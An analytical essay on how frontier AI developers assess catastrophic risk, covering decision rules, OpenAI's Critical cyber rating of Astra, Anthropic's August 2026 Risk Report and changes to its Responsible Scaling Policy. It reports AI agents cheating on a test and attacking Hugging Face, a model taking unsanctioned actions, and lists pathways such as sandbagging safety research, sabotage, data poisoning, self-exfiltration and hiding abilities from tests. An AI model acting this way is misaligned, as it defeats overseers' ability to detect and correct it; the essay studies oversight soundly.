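| Precautionary principle | Those who want protection must show a plausible danger, but not prove it | Protective measures may go ahead |
| "Cannot rule out" | Whoever says the model is below the threshold | The model counts as above the threshold |
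| Safety case | The developer, who must show that the system is safe enough | The system doesn't get approval |

A capability threshold is the easiest rule to apply, but somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Competition can also change the requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

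A *safety margin* is an allowance for errors in an assessment and for changes after it. The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires margins that allow for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation in the tests, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of the tasks in a test. The developer allows 10 percentage points for weak elicitation and another 15 for better tools after release, so it adds safeguards once a model completes 25%. Past errors are a sensible guide to the size of the margin. One rough guide is the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber ranges.

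Adding a margin to measured ability works badly when ability jumps between models, as it did on the Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate there was zero, and no reasonable margin would have covered GPT-6 Astra's.

The *precautionary principle* holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. The Code's signatories recognise its importance, especially where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. But this recognition is in the Code's introductory recitals, not in a numbered commitment, and the main consequence given there is only that developers should consider where adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. The principle also gives little help when both choices are dangerous. For example, if a model could help people both protect hospitals and attack them, either withholding or releasing it could cost lives.

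A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If evidence is missing, the case fails, which makes this the most demanding of the five rules. Its weakness is that the people who write the argument usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people involved had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

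### How OpenAI came to use "cannot rule out"

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the model as having High capability in biology and turned on the safeguards for that level. It had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

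OpenAI then took the same precaution with hacking, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* explains that a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary and compared it to how the company had approached biology in 2025. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model.

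OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. So by OpenAI's own final judgement, the precaution in August was justified. The precaution in biology is much harder to judge, because the safeguards have been on ever since.

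The rule is more burdensome at the Critical level, because OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well as at release. A false alarm at that level can stop work inside the company, rather than just adding some unnecessary filters as it would at High. OpenAI deserves some credit for applying the rule at Critical too.

Nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so the phrase "cannot rule out" is useful only if assessors agree beforehand on what result would be good enough. Saturated tests can't provide that result. If a developer has no harder tests, every new model counts as dangerous, and the rating no longer helps anyone decide which model needs the most protection.

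Anthropic has recently treated uncertainty differently from OpenAI. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That second judgement depends heavily on the opinions of a few specialists. Under OpenAI's rule, the same uncertainty could have put the model above the threshold. If assessors see a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a rule that requires proof of danger would place it below, while one that requires proof of safety would place it above.

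### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot on misalignment and found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now plans to publish a report every three to six months. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It deals with misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no separate chapter on cyberattacks by customers, which Zvi calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

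The misalignment chapter has the most fully developed argument. It imagines a model with access to important systems inside an organisation that tampers with them, or with people's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen:

- The model quietly puts less effort into safety research.
- It deliberately sabotages particular safety research.
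- It hides weaknesses in code for later models to exploit.
- It corrupts the training data of later models.
- It copies itself out of the company and operates alone.
- It keeps running unnoticed inside the company.
- It undermines research at other AI developers.
- It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned only if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This definition excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

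Anthropic then divides the total expected harm into three parts:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{eight pathways}} + R_{\text{other pathways}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

"Engineered" misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system has deliberately put into the model. For the eight pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it has reason to think exists from misalignment it doesn't know about. Unknown misalignment can be *pervasive*, appearing across many situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of the harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic rates these in words:

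| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share nobody prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with the harm (Claim 4) | Included in the rating on the left | Low (Claim 5) |

The claims in the table depend heavily on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the checks Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he points out that a model with these abilities might recognise the tests and hide its abilities.

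For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that when its models have misbehaved, they were trying to do the task they were given, and that it has seen no sign of hidden aims. For Claim 3, it cites its earlier models, which were trained in similar ways and showed no severe, pervasive misalignment. It also trained a model to be misaligned, and the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic has become less sure of this last argument after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Claim 4 uses weaker versions of the same arguments, because a problem that appears only in rare situations is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

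Claim 5 is itself a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then stop the harm. If each step had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, all four would happen only about 66% of the time. Claim 6 is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Zvi disagrees even with this, since a company that hasn't noticed a problem is unlikely to have dealt with it.

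Anthropic concludes that these arguments probably still support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Zvi is inclined to say "medium". Nobody can settle the disagreement, because none of these words has a strict definition.

The claims can also fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if Claim 1 is true and 1 in 500 if it is false, and there is a 2% chance that it is false. The overall chance is then about 1 in 20,000, and about 80% of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

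### The weakest link

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, but Claim 7 has the weakest support. This is the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways outside the list of eight add little risk. Anthropic's main evidence is that it searched carefully and has an answer for each pathway it found. As Zvi objects, good answers to eight dangers Anthropic had already thought about are little evidence of how it would cope with one it hadn't.

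Such a list can miss harm like that from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test and did much of the damage incidentally. A model that does harm while doing its task doesn't fit easily into a list of ways to sabotage research or escape. Anthropic could reply that the harm from that attack was far from catastrophic, and that most unlisted routes would still require a model to hide what it was doing. The second reply is weaker for incidental harm, because an agent that isn't trying to hide can still go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring it.

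The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest break-in the company had reported to him went undetected for about three months. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. The break-ins happened in tests, so they are not direct evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its internal agents. But they weaken any argument of the form "we would have noticed", which Claims 3, 4 and 5 all use.

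Anthropic could test Claim 7 by asking a team that hasn't seen its list of pathways to write another, then using the overlap to estimate how many pathways both lists miss.

### Limitations and outside reviews

Anthropic says its misalignment chapter covers current models, including the unreleased Model 2, but not the risks that future models will pose. It admits that it could be wrong about covert capabilities, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. According to Axios, Anthropic is also less confident because its task-based tests no longer capture improvements in capability. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, which left a serious gap in the evidence for Claim 2.

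The chapter on automated research has more numbers. Anthropic's threshold is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to help. One sign Anthropic uses to judge how close its models are is CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the causes of past problems inside the company. Model 2 found 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers can see the size of this gap and check whether it has shrunk in the next report, which they can't do with a rating of "low". However, the percentages don't measure the share of all research work that a model can do, because Anthropic left out tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably.

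In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had found that the February version of this chapter did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR was judging the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable, judging that Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

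The August report had less outside scrutiny before publication. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Zvi notes that the Trust had not requested one, and thinks it should next time. SecureBio's review of the chapter on biological weapons is useful but does not cover misalignment. The later system card for Mythos 5.1 updates some of the ratings but does not replace the full argument.

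### Going ahead despite the risk

An assessment matters most when a bad result would change what the developer does. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to stop if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough.

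Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It must instead explain its decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to declare that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to continue. If it continues partly because its own models add little to that risk, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

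The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may leave the most capable models to less careful rivals. A promise that nobody expects the company to keep is also worth little, and publishing the reasons for continuing may be more honest. But a commitment to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the business, and competition will nearly always provide a reason not to pause. Anthropic's decision now depends partly on what other companies do, so evidence that a model is dangerous may not be enough to make the company pause.

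Developers can also change the threshold. The August report falls under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Zvi points out that the threshold for new biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human expertise, not other ways it might help. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it and seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He would still prefer companies to keep to thresholds they now think are wrong, even though this has drawbacks, because thresholds are set in advance to help companies resist rationalisation under pressure to release.

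### When to assess again

Even a good assessment goes out of date, so developers should decide in advance what would make them repeat it. The Code requires them to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A developer might write that its argument fails if a model completes a certain cyber range or if someone finds a general way around its filters. Outsiders such as the EU's AI Office can then check whether either has happened, without relying on the developer to admit that its argument was weak.

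New capabilities are the most obvious reason to update an assessment. Under the Code, incidents and near misses also count, including those that involve a similar model, so the attack by OpenAI's agents could be a reason for another company to reassess its own agents. Developers must also update an assessment if they learn that their tests were less valid than they thought, or if much better tests become available.

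A failed safeguard can lead assessors to revise an earlier rating as well as the current one. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off on its contractor platforms, and The Next Web reports that the company revised its February assessment of these weapons. According to Zvi, the February rating changed from "very low" to "low". One of the assumptions behind the first rating had turned out to be false, though the models had not changed since February.

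Some changes don't produce an obvious event, so assessors also need a deadline. The Code generally requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market, with exceptions if, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed. At the two growth rates in METR's January 2026 table, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2 in six months. A developer that relies on the deadline alone could be using an assessment written for a much weaker generation of models.
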